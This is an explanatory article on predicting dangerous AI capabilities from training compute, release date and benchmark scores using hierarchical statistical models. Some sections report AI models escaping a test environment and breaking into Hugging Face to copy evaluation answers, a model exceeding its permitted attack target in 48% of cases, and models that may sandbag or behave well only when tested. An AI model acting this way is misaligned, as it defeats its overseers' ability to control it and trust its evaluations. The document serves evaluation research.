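# Predicting dangerous AI capabilities from training compute, release date and benchmark scores with hierarchical models

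## Why one base rate does not fit all AI models

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tasks that tests whether an AI model has an ability that could enable severe harm, such as autonomous hacking, help with biological weapons, or self-replication, in which the model sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. AI companies, government institutes and university groups run these evaluations, and each one requires time, money and access. Before anyone tests a new model, an analyst can use past results to estimate how likely it is to have the dangerous capability from facts that are easier to get: the amount of computation used to train it, its release date, and its scores on general benchmarks.

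The usual tool is a hierarchical model. This is a type of statistical model, a set of equations that an analyst uses here to judge AI models. It gives each AI model its own unknown level of the capability and treats all the levels as coming from one distribution, which the analyst estimates using the whole set of results. Statisticians developed these methods decades ago on problems such as batting averages and census incomes. AI researchers have related training compute, release date and benchmark scores to capability in separate studies.

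### The base rate

The simplest estimate of whether an AI model has a dangerous capability is the base rate, the share of tested models that showed it. This ignores training compute, release date and benchmark scores. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports self-replication in 11 of 32 AI models, or 34%, so the base rate gives a 33rd model a 34% chance as well. With only 32 results, that figure is noisy (a standard 95% interval runs from about 20% to 52%). The larger problem is that even a thousand results, which would narrow the interval, would leave a figure that is wrong for most of the models it might be applied to.

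The 32 AI models in the sample range from Falcon3-1B, with 1.67 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to two versions of Mistral Large with 123 billion. The smallest model that succeeded had about 14 billion. None of the 15 models smaller than that succeeded, while 11 of the other 17 (65%) did. The overall success rate of 34% therefore fits neither group. It is far too high for a new model with one billion parameters and almost certainly too low for a new frontier system, one of the most capable of its time, because the newest model in the sample dates from January 2025 and even the best ranked well below the leading proprietary systems on public scoreboards.

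Change over time can by itself make a pooled figure misleading. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems, success rates on self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These are success rates on tasks, not shares of AI models, so they are not directly comparable with 11 of 32. But an average over the whole period would be far too high for the earliest systems and far too low for the latest.

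Computing the base rate only among AI models that resemble the new one quickly leaves too few cases. Seven of the 32 models have at least 70 billion parameters, and only two of those seven came out in December 2024 or later. A base rate computed from two models can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The analyst needs a method that accounts for the differences between AI models while still learning from all 32.

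### Exchangeability

Using a single base rate assumes that the models' results are exchangeable. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) explains exchangeability as a judgement that the labels on the units are "uninformative". Formally, a set of results is exchangeable if every pattern of outcomes keeps the same probability when the labels are shuffled. Someone who knows only that there are 32 AI models, numbered 1 to 32, can make this assumption. It fails once they know the models' names, because nobody would consider "Falcon3-1B succeeds and Mistral Large fails" as likely as the reverse.

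Exchangeability among all AI models can be replaced by a weaker condition, exchangeability among models with the same predictor values (training compute, release date and benchmark score). Two such models meet this condition if nothing else known in advance indicates which is more likely to have the dangerous capability. Bernardo gives the example of a drug trial with several doses, both sexes and several ethnic groups. Treating all the measurements as exchangeable would be unreasonable, but it is often reasonable to do so within one combination of dose, sex and ethnic group.

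Units can be exchangeable even if they differ a great deal, as long as the analyst cannot tell beforehand in which direction. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (Gelman, 2022) makes this point in reply to an objection that the statistician Oscar Kempthorne raised in 1972, that schools plainly differ and so cannot be treated as exchangeable. Differences that the analyst does know about, such as a school's past records, go into the statistical model as predictors.

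AI models with the same three predictor values may still not be exchangeable. For example, if one developer is known to have trained its model heavily on hacking exercises, the equations should include that fact too. A commenter on Gelman's post notes that anyone who assumes exchangeability must make the same forecast from a given number of successes and failures, whether the successes are scattered or consecutive. But if AI models are listed in order of release, a run of successes at the end would be the most important pattern in the data.

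### Three predictors

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some developers publish this figure. For other models, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates it where it can. The database has a value for 1,429 of its 3,731 entries, or 38%. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes one method that multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the fraction of their capacity in use, and another that multiplies six by the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments), the first method gives about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP and the second gives 8.4 × 10²³. The methods do not always agree this closely, and Epoch AI's confidence grades allow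 for errors by a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 in either direction. When it has no other way to estimate compute, Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how benchmarks and compute relate, because they are already based on an assumed relationship between the two.

Compute is the first of the three predictors available, because a developer has to reserve the hardware before training starts. European law relies on this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as a threshold for recognising a general-purpose AI model, and heavier duties apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or expecting to cross it.

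Release date is the easiest of the three predictors to obtain. Developers announce it, and Epoch AI lists a date for 3,718 of its 3,731 entries, using the middle of the month or year when the source gives no exact day. The date is a proxy for unrecorded improvements over time, such as better training methods, better data and more post-training (the work that follows the main training run). For an unreleased AI model, an analyst has to use the planned date, which is usually accurate to within months.

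General benchmark scores become available last, because someone has to run the finished AI model to get them. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and results on them tend to move together. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark put the AI models in the same order. This makes it reasonable to combine many scores into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks and estimates each one's difficulty from the results of AI models that took several of them. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires results on at least four benchmarks before giving an AI model a score. The index can mislead as a predictor because developers can train toward popular benchmarks, which inflates the score, and because a specialised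 AI model may score low overall while being very able in its own field, which matters if that field is hacking.

### From probability to logit

The probability that a statistical model calculates from these predictors has to stay between 0 and 100%, but a straight line eventually leaves that range. For example, a line that rises by 40 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute soon passes 100%.

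The standard way around this starts from odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. For 11 of 32, the odds are 11 to 21, or 0.52. Odds have no upper limit but cannot fall below zero, so the next step is to take their natural logarithm, called the logit, which can be any number. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, higher probabilities have positive logits, and lower ones have negative logits. For 11 of 32, or 34%, the logit is −0.65. Logistic regression draws a straight line on this scale, then converts the line's values back to probabilities. The analyst chooses the line's height and slope to make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible.

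In an invented example, suppose an AI model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has odds of 1 to 2 of having a dangerous capability, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies those odds by six.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Odds | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 to 72 | −4.28 | 1.4% |
| 10²³ | 1 to 12 | −2.48 | 7.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 1 to 2 | −0.69 | 33% |
| 10²⁵ | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 10²⁶ | 18 to 1 | 2.89 | 95% |

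Each step in compute adds 1.79 to the logit, but the probability rises by 6 percentage points at first, then by 26, 42 and 20. Extra compute therefore changes the forecast most when the outcome is most uncertain. Release date and benchmark score also each add their own amount to the logit.

### Shrinkage toward a regression line

A regression on compute, release date and benchmark scores will not capture everything about an individual AI model. That AI model's own test results also carry information, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the regression and how much to give the results. Success counts alone give poor estimates when data are scarce. None of the 15 smallest AI models in the self-replication study succeeded, but this does not show that their chance of success is zero. A true success rate of 18% would produce 15 failures in a row about one time in twenty.

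Statisticians have worked on this question since the 1950s. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, trace the answer to Charles Stein. He proved in 1956 that when someone estimates three or more averages at once, pulling them all toward a common guess gives a smaller total squared error than leaving each at its measured value. This is called shrinkage, or partial pooling.

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) took 18 baseball players' batting averages after 45 times at bat in the 1970 season, moved each one 79% of the way to the group average, and compared the results with the rest of the season. Total squared error, on a transformed scale, fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the adjusted estimate was closer than the original for 15 of the 18 players.

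One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included as an unusually good hitter. Shrinkage cut his .400 batting average to an estimate of .290, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Stein's guarantee covers the total expected squared error over all the players, and the error for a single player can grow to 4.6 times that of the raw average. A frontier system is exceptional in the same way. People most want to get its estimate right, and shrinking that estimate toward the average of all tested AI models would understate its capabilities.

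Efron and Morris's remedy was to cap how far any one estimate could move. A more general remedy is to change what the estimates move toward. In the 1970s the US Census Bureau had to supply income figures for thousands of small places so that the federal government could share out revenue. Fay (2024) recalls in *The Area-Level Model* that the figures came from a 20% sample, and that for places with fewer than 500 people the Bureau had been substituting the county average. This base rate gave rich and poor villages in the same county the same figure. In 1979 Fay and his colleague Herriot replaced it with a prediction for each place based on its housing values, its tax records and the county's income. They then shrank the place's own sample figure toward that prediction, and shrank it more when the sample was noisier. Limited evidence from special censuses supported the change, and the Bureau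 adopted the new figures.

Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation*, extended the idea to predictions from any method, including machine learning. "Covariate" is another word for predictor, and "empirical Bayes" means that the data determine how far each estimate moves toward the prediction. They illustrate it with film ratings. *Pulp Fiction* has a score of 4.2 out of 5 from more than 50,000 reviews, so its estimate can stay there. *Urban Justice* has 1.6 from fewer than 20, so its estimate should rely more on what its genre, length and cast predict. The weight depends on the noise in a film's own rating and the spread of true ratings around the prediction. If these are equal, the best estimate lies halfway between rating and prediction. Ignatiadis and Wager also proved that under fairly general conditions the combination is more accurate than either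 the raw rating or the prediction alone, even if the assumed bell curves are wrong.

Gelman argues that the data limit how much shrinkage can make unrelated units look alike. Such units usually lie far apart, so the model estimates a large spread and shrinks their estimates very little.

### Before and after a test

If nobody has tested an AI model for a dangerous capability, the prediction is the whole estimate and serves as a starting probability. A developer can calculate a rough probability from planned compute before training begins, then refine it with benchmark scores in time to decide how thorough the dangerous-capability evaluation should be.

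The probability predicted before an evaluation also helps to interpret the result. Suppose a test misses the dangerous capability one time in five when it is present and never raises a false alarm. A negative result then multiplies the odds that the capability is present by one fifth. If two AI models from the invented table both test negative, the odds for the one trained on 10²³ FLOP fall from 1:12 to 1:60, a probability under 2%, and the testers can probably stop there. The odds for the one trained on 10²⁵ FLOP fall from 3:1 to 3:5, which is still a probability of 38%, so the testers have reason to recheck their tools, their prompts and the time they allowed before anyone relies on that result.

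## What is being predicted when a model is called dangerous

An analyst who calls an AI model dangerous could be predicting any of four outcomes: a score on a test, a score above a danger threshold, the ability to cause harm in the world, or harm that actually happens. Only test scores and, less consistently, threshold results are available for many AI models. Most people want to know about the ability to cause harm, but inferring it from a test score requires further assumptions.

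### From test score to harm

A test score is usually the share of questions that an AI model answers correctly or of tasks that it completes. Somebody has to choose the score at which a model counts as dangerous, and AI developers have often not explained their choice. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, noted that OpenAI placed its models just short of its high-risk level for biology, although its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI did not say what result would have put a model at the high-risk level. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that in one trial Anthropic set its threshold at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not publish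 the range of the scale.

A developer may also act before its AI model crosses any threshold. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out the risk, not because it had shown that the risk was there. An analyst who codes such announcements as yes or no would partly be predicting how cautious each developer is. It is safer to apply one test and one threshold to every AI model.

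An AI model's ability to cause harm depends on who is using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a skill as dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on causing some harm. An AI model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so it changes little for an individual, but it may change more for a state that already has the staff and the industry. A model's dangerousness therefore has no definite value to predict until the analyst has named both the actor and the harm.

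Harm depends on access, safeguards and defenders as well as on a model's capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. One such event proves that the ability exists, but even years without one would not rule it out. Severe cases are also far too rare to fit a curve to.

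### Biology tests in 2025

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published by June 2025 about their tests for biological risk. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory procedures; LAB-Bench, which covers general biology research tasks; and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers hazardous knowledge. On most public biology benchmarks, AI models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test were still below the maximum, but o3's 43.8% was about twice the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged on questions in their own specialities.

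*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) warns against equating a high score with danger. Li, Pan and colleagues wrote 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four possible answers. Because a public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, they asked about related knowledge, such as research that comes before the dangerous step, and removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. They reasoned that an AI model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

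Li and colleagues checked WMDP against 122 sensitive biology questions they had held back. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models. This supports WMDP as a measure of knowledge, though two models are a small sample. The check does not measure what anyone could do with the knowledge.

Ho and Berg came to a similar view of biology benchmarks in general: a low score is good evidence that an AI model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of the AI models that could help a novice build a weapon pass a certain test, and so do 60% of those that could not. If an AI model starts with a 50% chance of having the ability, failing the test lowers that chance to 11%, but passing raises it only to 61%. Even a regression that predicted every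 pass perfectly could therefore support only a 61% chance that a model predicted to pass has the ability.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured the ability more directly. In this trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. 77 of them could use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's is wide, from about 0.25 to 2.6.

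The researchers then fitted a hierarchical model that partially pooled the results across tasks, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so even the pooled data could not rule out that AI lowered success or that it raised it substantially. The benefit was clear on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI and 5.1% without it. The best AI models of mid-2025 could outscore virologists on a written test, but their value to a novice in the laboratory remained undetermined.

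Findings like these go out of date quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused hacking challenges from an earlier study by RAND, an American research institute. In the earlier study, people using chatbots from August 2025 had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour with simple prompts. Hacking also requires no laboratory work, so a good test score is closer to the ability to cause harm than it is in fields that do.

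### Elicitation

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out an AI model's full ability through tools, prompts and token budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of token budget using The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AI models completed more steps as their budgets grew. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

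AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, on a separate set of hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

The token budgets that affect whether a model succeeds have kept growing. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, and succeeded every time. With a cap of 50 million tokens, at least half of those runs would have counted as failures.

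Tokens are only one part of elicitation. Stein-Perlman describes a Google DeepMind test of AI research skills on which the reported score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed several attempts. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% by using better methods.

Weak elicitation makes scores, and therefore the fitted curve, too low. A fixed token cap also makes the curve too flat, because it lowers the scores of the newest and strongest AI models the most. The curve can instead be too steep if testers give later AI models larger token budgets. On The Last Ones, AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at most 10 million tokens and gave later AI models up to 100 million. A regression on each AI model's best result would therefore attribute some of the effect of the larger budget to release date. AISI's charts avoid this by showing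 progress at every budget, and an analyst can do something similar by adding token budget as a predictor.

### Ceilings

Some tests have become too easy to measure the best AI models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in one hacking suite on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Each task would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate.

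A perfect score shows only that an AI model's ability exceeds some bound. Statisticians call this censoring. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points of ability, but the test cannot record more than 4.

| Training compute (FLOP) | True ability | Recorded ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 2 |
| 10²⁵ | 4 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ | 6 | 4 |

A straight line through the recorded values rises by only 1.4 points per tenfold increase in training compute. It predicts an ability of 6 for an AI model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, when the true value would be 8. Ceilings therefore flatten the curve and lead the analyst to underestimate the next frontier system. A test that is too hard for weak AI models also flattens the curve, because they all score zero no matter how far their abilities fall below the test's range.

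Analysts usually correct for this by recording the last value as "4 or more" instead of exactly 4, then fitting the curve that makes a result in that range probable. This removes the false precision but cannot recover the missing information, so the estimate for the strongest AI models relies heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the outcome is a danger threshold below the ceiling, the ceiling causes no problem, since the analyst knows that an AI model that reached it has crossed the threshold.

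Other measurements, such as run time and cost, can sometimes separate AI models that share a perfect score. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. But the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model.

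AISI thinks these results support OpenAI's judgement that both AI models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. But the results come from a test, and Zorz lists several ways in which Zero Energy was easier than a well-defended network: nobody responded to alarms, one set of Windows protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the AI models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

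### Selection

Testers do not choose AI models at random. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, that AISI had picked as candidates to lead the field. This need not bias the curve. If testers choose by compute, release date or benchmark score, and the equations include those predictors, the analyst just has fewer results for weaker models and a less certain curve at that end.

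Bias arises when testers choose which AI models to test based on something the equations leave out, such as early signs of unusual hacking skill. The tested models are then more capable than others with the same compute, so the curve is too high for an ordinary model. The error will probably be largest for small models, because testers examine most of the largest models anyway but may test a small one only if it seems exceptional. This also makes the curve too flat.

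Developers also differ in how much they publish. Ho and Berg counted ten biological-risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had carried out any. They also point out that developers have a reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result can bring extra safety requirements. The curve is too low, especially near the frontier, if developers withhold high scores, and too high if testers publish alarming results but not dull ones. The published scores are not enough to determine which effect is larger, and collecting more would not help if the same gaps remained.

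### Ability and willingness

An AI model may be able to carry out an attack and still refuse, so testers who want to measure ability try to remove refusals. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes switched off system-level safeguards on the closed US models they compared with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. On the test The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. If the testers had left the US safeguards on and counted refusals as failures, the fitted curve would have underestimated ability, most of all for models with the strongest safeguards.

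Ability and willingness can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI tested whether an AI model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Combining ability and willingness into a single danger score could hide both changes, so each needs its own regression.

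Both kinds of test become harder to interpret if the AI model recognises them. In the Hugging Face incident, the AI models broke into the company's systems to get solutions to the evaluation they were taking, so they had almost certainly recognised it as an evaluation. Copying answers inflates the score for the skill being tested, and deliberate underperformance would lower it. Tests of willingness would probably err by making an AI model look too safe, because one that behaves well only when it recognises a test could still score 0% on overstepping its permissions.

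## The hierarchical model step by step

A hierarchical model separates chance variation in test scores from real differences in ability between AI models, so the analyst can estimate the size of each.

### The equations

Suppose AI model i belongs to family j, a group of AI models that share the same pre-training. The statistical model for its test result has four lines:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

logit pᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + fⱼ + uᵢ

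fⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ)

uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ)

The sign ~ means "follows the distribution", and Normal(0, σ) is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yᵢ | Number of trials in which AI model i succeeds |
| nᵢ | Number of trials it attempts |
| pᵢ | Its true success rate on such trials, which nobody observes directly |
| xᵢ | Its predictor value, such as a general capability index |
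| a | Average logit for AI models with x = 0 |
| b | Change in the logit when x rises by 1 |
| fⱼ | Family effect: how far family j as a whole lies above or below the line |
| uᵢ | Individual effect: how far AI model i lies above or below its family's level |
| τ, σ | Spreads of the family effects and the individual effects |

The Binomial line accounts for luck by treating the trials as independent attempts with the same chance of success, like tosses of a biased coin. An AI model with a true success rate of 30% averages three successes in ten trials, but it fails all ten about 3% of the time. Eleven different tasks fit this assumption better than eleven attempts at one task, because an AI model that fails a task once will often fail it every time.

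The logit line is an ordinary logistic regression with two corrections added. With several predictors, b·xᵢ becomes a sum, such as b₁·compute + b₂·date + b₃·index. The coefficients are the same for every AI model and, in this version, at every date.

The two Normal lines make the statistical model hierarchical. If both spreads were zero, all AI models with the same predictor values would have the same success rate, and any difference in their results would be due to chance. The larger the spreads, the less each estimate shrinks toward the regression line.

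Giving every family or AI model its own unrestricted coefficient works badly when results are sparse. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of 7 AI models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, explains that hundreds of free coefficients would fit the noise, while coefficients from a common distribution move toward zero where there is little data. A prior is the distribution an analyst assigns to an unknown quantity before seeing the data. Leaving a coefficient free amounts to using a flat prior, which treats every value as equally plausible, however extreme.

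### A constructed example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The predictor x is a general capability index, centred at 140 and scaled by 10, so an index of 150 gives x = 1. From the results of earlier AI models, the analyst estimates a at −2 (standard deviation 0.4) and b at 1.5 (standard deviation 0.5), with independent errors. The individual spread σ is 0.8, and there is no family effect. An AI model crosses the danger threshold if its true success rate is above one half, meaning a logit above 0.

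Consider a new AI model with an index of 150. Its predicted logit is −2 + 1.5 × 1 = −0.5, a success rate of 38%. To get the uncertainty, the analyst adds the variances (squared standard deviations) of the intercept, the slope and the individual effect:

0.4² + (1 × 0.5)² + 0.8² = 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 1.05

The standard deviation is the square root of 1.05, or 1.02. This puts the threshold 0.49 standard deviations above the prediction, so the AI model has about a 31% chance of exceeding it. The individual effect contributes 61% of the variance, so most of the uncertainty would remain even if the line were known perfectly. At an index of 170, the error in the slope would be multiplied by three, making the forecast much less certain.

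The testers then run 11 trials, and the AI model succeeds in 2. The observed logit is the logarithm of 2/9, or −1.50. Its standard error is √(1/2 + 1/9) = 0.78. The analyst combines the test with the prediction using the shrinkage formula:

new estimate = w × observed logit + (1 − w) × predicted logit, where w = V / (V + s²)

Here V is the variance of the prediction, 1.05, and s² is the squared standard error of the test, 0.61. This gives w = 0.63, so the new estimate is 0.63 × (−1.50) + 0.37 × (−0.50) = −1.13, which corresponds to a success rate of 24%. Its variance is V × s² / (V + s²) = 0.39, so its standard deviation is 0.62.

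| | Logit | Standard deviation | Success rate | Chance above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the test | −0.50 | 1.02 | 38% | 31% |
| Test result alone | −1.50 | 0.78 | 18% | 3% |
| Prediction and test combined | −1.13 | 0.62 | 24% | 3% |

The prediction raises the estimated success rate from 18% to 24% but hardly changes the chance of exceeding the threshold, because it also reduces the uncertainty. The prediction would have less influence if the test were larger. With 20 successes in 110 trials, the weight on the test would rise to 95% and the estimate would be 19%.

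*On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) gives the same formula for the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression. The new estimate is a weighted average of the estimate from the data and the prior mean, and the prior mean gets less weight as the prior's variance grows. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) applies the formula to logistic regression by replacing the success counts with approximately normal observations and treating the prior as additional data.

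With 11 trials, the normal approximation is rough. Calculating directly from the Binomial distribution gives an estimate of −1.22 (23%) and a 1.6% chance of danger, about half the figure in the table. The approximation overstates the chance here, but it can also understate it. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used a related shortcut on small samples and reports that it gives too little probability to extreme values. When a decision depends on whether a risk is 1% or 3%, the direct calculation is worth the small extra effort.

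### Fine-tunes and distillations

AI developers rarely release just one version of a model. They and others fine-tune a base model by training it further for chat, coding or some other use, and distil large models by training smaller ones on their outputs. The resulting models inherit much of their ability from the original. If a base model's training data contained little about hacking, for example, ten fine-tunes of it may all do poorly on hacking tests for that reason, so their results are not ten independent pieces of evidence about how the index relates to hacking ability.

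The family spread τ and the individual spread σ determine how much information the extra results add. The correlation between two relatives' deviations from the line is ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²), and m relatives carry as much information about the line's height as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated AI models. Suppose the constructed example had a family spread of 0.6 alongside its individual spread of 0.8. Then ρ would be 0.36, and ten fine-tunes of one base would carry as much information as 2.4 unrelated AI models. Even an unlimited number would carry only as much as 2.8. An analyst who treated the ten as independent would get a standard error about half as large as it should be.

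The same arithmetic applies to repeated answers from one AI model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates. On one of its four data sets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty such answers carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

Studies agree less on how closely related models resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 AI models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. A shared base architecture added about 8 percentage points and a shared developer about 7, after adjusting for accuracy and other traits. On another leaderboard, two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that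 both got wrong. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between related models and other pairs. Both studies compared errors on individual questions, not overall ability, and neither used dangerous-capability tests. An analyst should therefore estimate the family spread from the data being modelled, not take a value from these studies.

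Family labels can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no published connection between the two. If one AI model is an undisclosed distillation of another, the hierarchical model will treat the two as unrelated and give the distilled model's results too much weight.

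A large analysis of public benchmarks shows how hard it is to decide which models belong to the same family. *Sloth* (2024) assumed that size and training data affect skills in the same way across families, but that families differ in how efficiently they use them. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) developed this into a statistical model with normally distributed family effects and fitted it to 285 AI models. They placed fine-tuned versions in separate families from their bases because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict, which gave 170 families. Llama 3 Instruct can therefore differ from Llama 3, but a strong result for one does not raise the estimated family effect of the other. Adding a level of effects that groups fine-tuned families under their common base would account for both their differences and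 their similarities.

### An average curve, a known family and a new family

The same fitted equations give three forecasts for a given index that are easy to confuse. The average curve, a + b·x, describes a typical AI model. A forecast for a new AI model in a known family adds the family effect, estimated from earlier members, and an unknown individual effect. A forecast for a new AI model in a new family must also allow for an unknown family effect.

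The constructed example shows the difference, again with a family spread of 0.6. Suppose that one family's effect is estimated from its earlier members as +0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the error in this estimate is independent of the other errors.

| Forecast at an index of 150 | Central success rate | 95% range | Chance above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average curve | 38% | 15% to 68% | 22% |
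| New AI model, known family | 50% | 11% to 89% | 50% |
| New AI model, new family | 38% | 6% to 86% | 34% |

Published charts often show the average curve with a shaded band around it. The band narrows as more AI models are tested, and with enough data it would almost disappear. But even if the analyst knew the curve exactly, the 95% range for a new AI model in a new family would still run from 8% to 81%. Someone who reads the band as a forecast for the next release will be too confident.

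Cai and colleagues tested forecasts for known families by withholding AI models such as Llama 3 70B, fitting the equations to data that included smaller members of the same families, and calculating 95% ranges for the missing scores. They also removed every relative of the same size as the withheld AI model, because a score from a close copy would have made the forecast look better than it was. Nearly all the ranges contained the true scores. The width of the ranges came mostly from variation around the curve rather than uncertainty about where the curve lay, so more data of the same kind would not have narrowed them much. The results are encouraging for forecasting the next member of an established family, but the test did not measure accuracy for a developer's first release. It also used ordinary benchmarks rather than measures of dangerous capabilities.

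A similar distinction, between tasks that people attempted and new ones, applies to the trial of laboratory novices by Hong and colleagues. For the three core tasks that people attempted, the hierarchical model estimated the effect of AI access as a factor of 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The factor of 1.4 for a typical task is a prediction for a task that nobody attempted, so it is the relevant estimate for someone worried about a different laboratory procedure.

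### Estimating the spreads

The constructed example treated the individual spread as known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it, using either empirical Bayes or full Bayes. Empirical Bayes finds the spreads that make the observed results most probable, then plugs them into the equations as if they were exact. Full Bayes puts priors on the spreads and averages the forecast over all plausible values.

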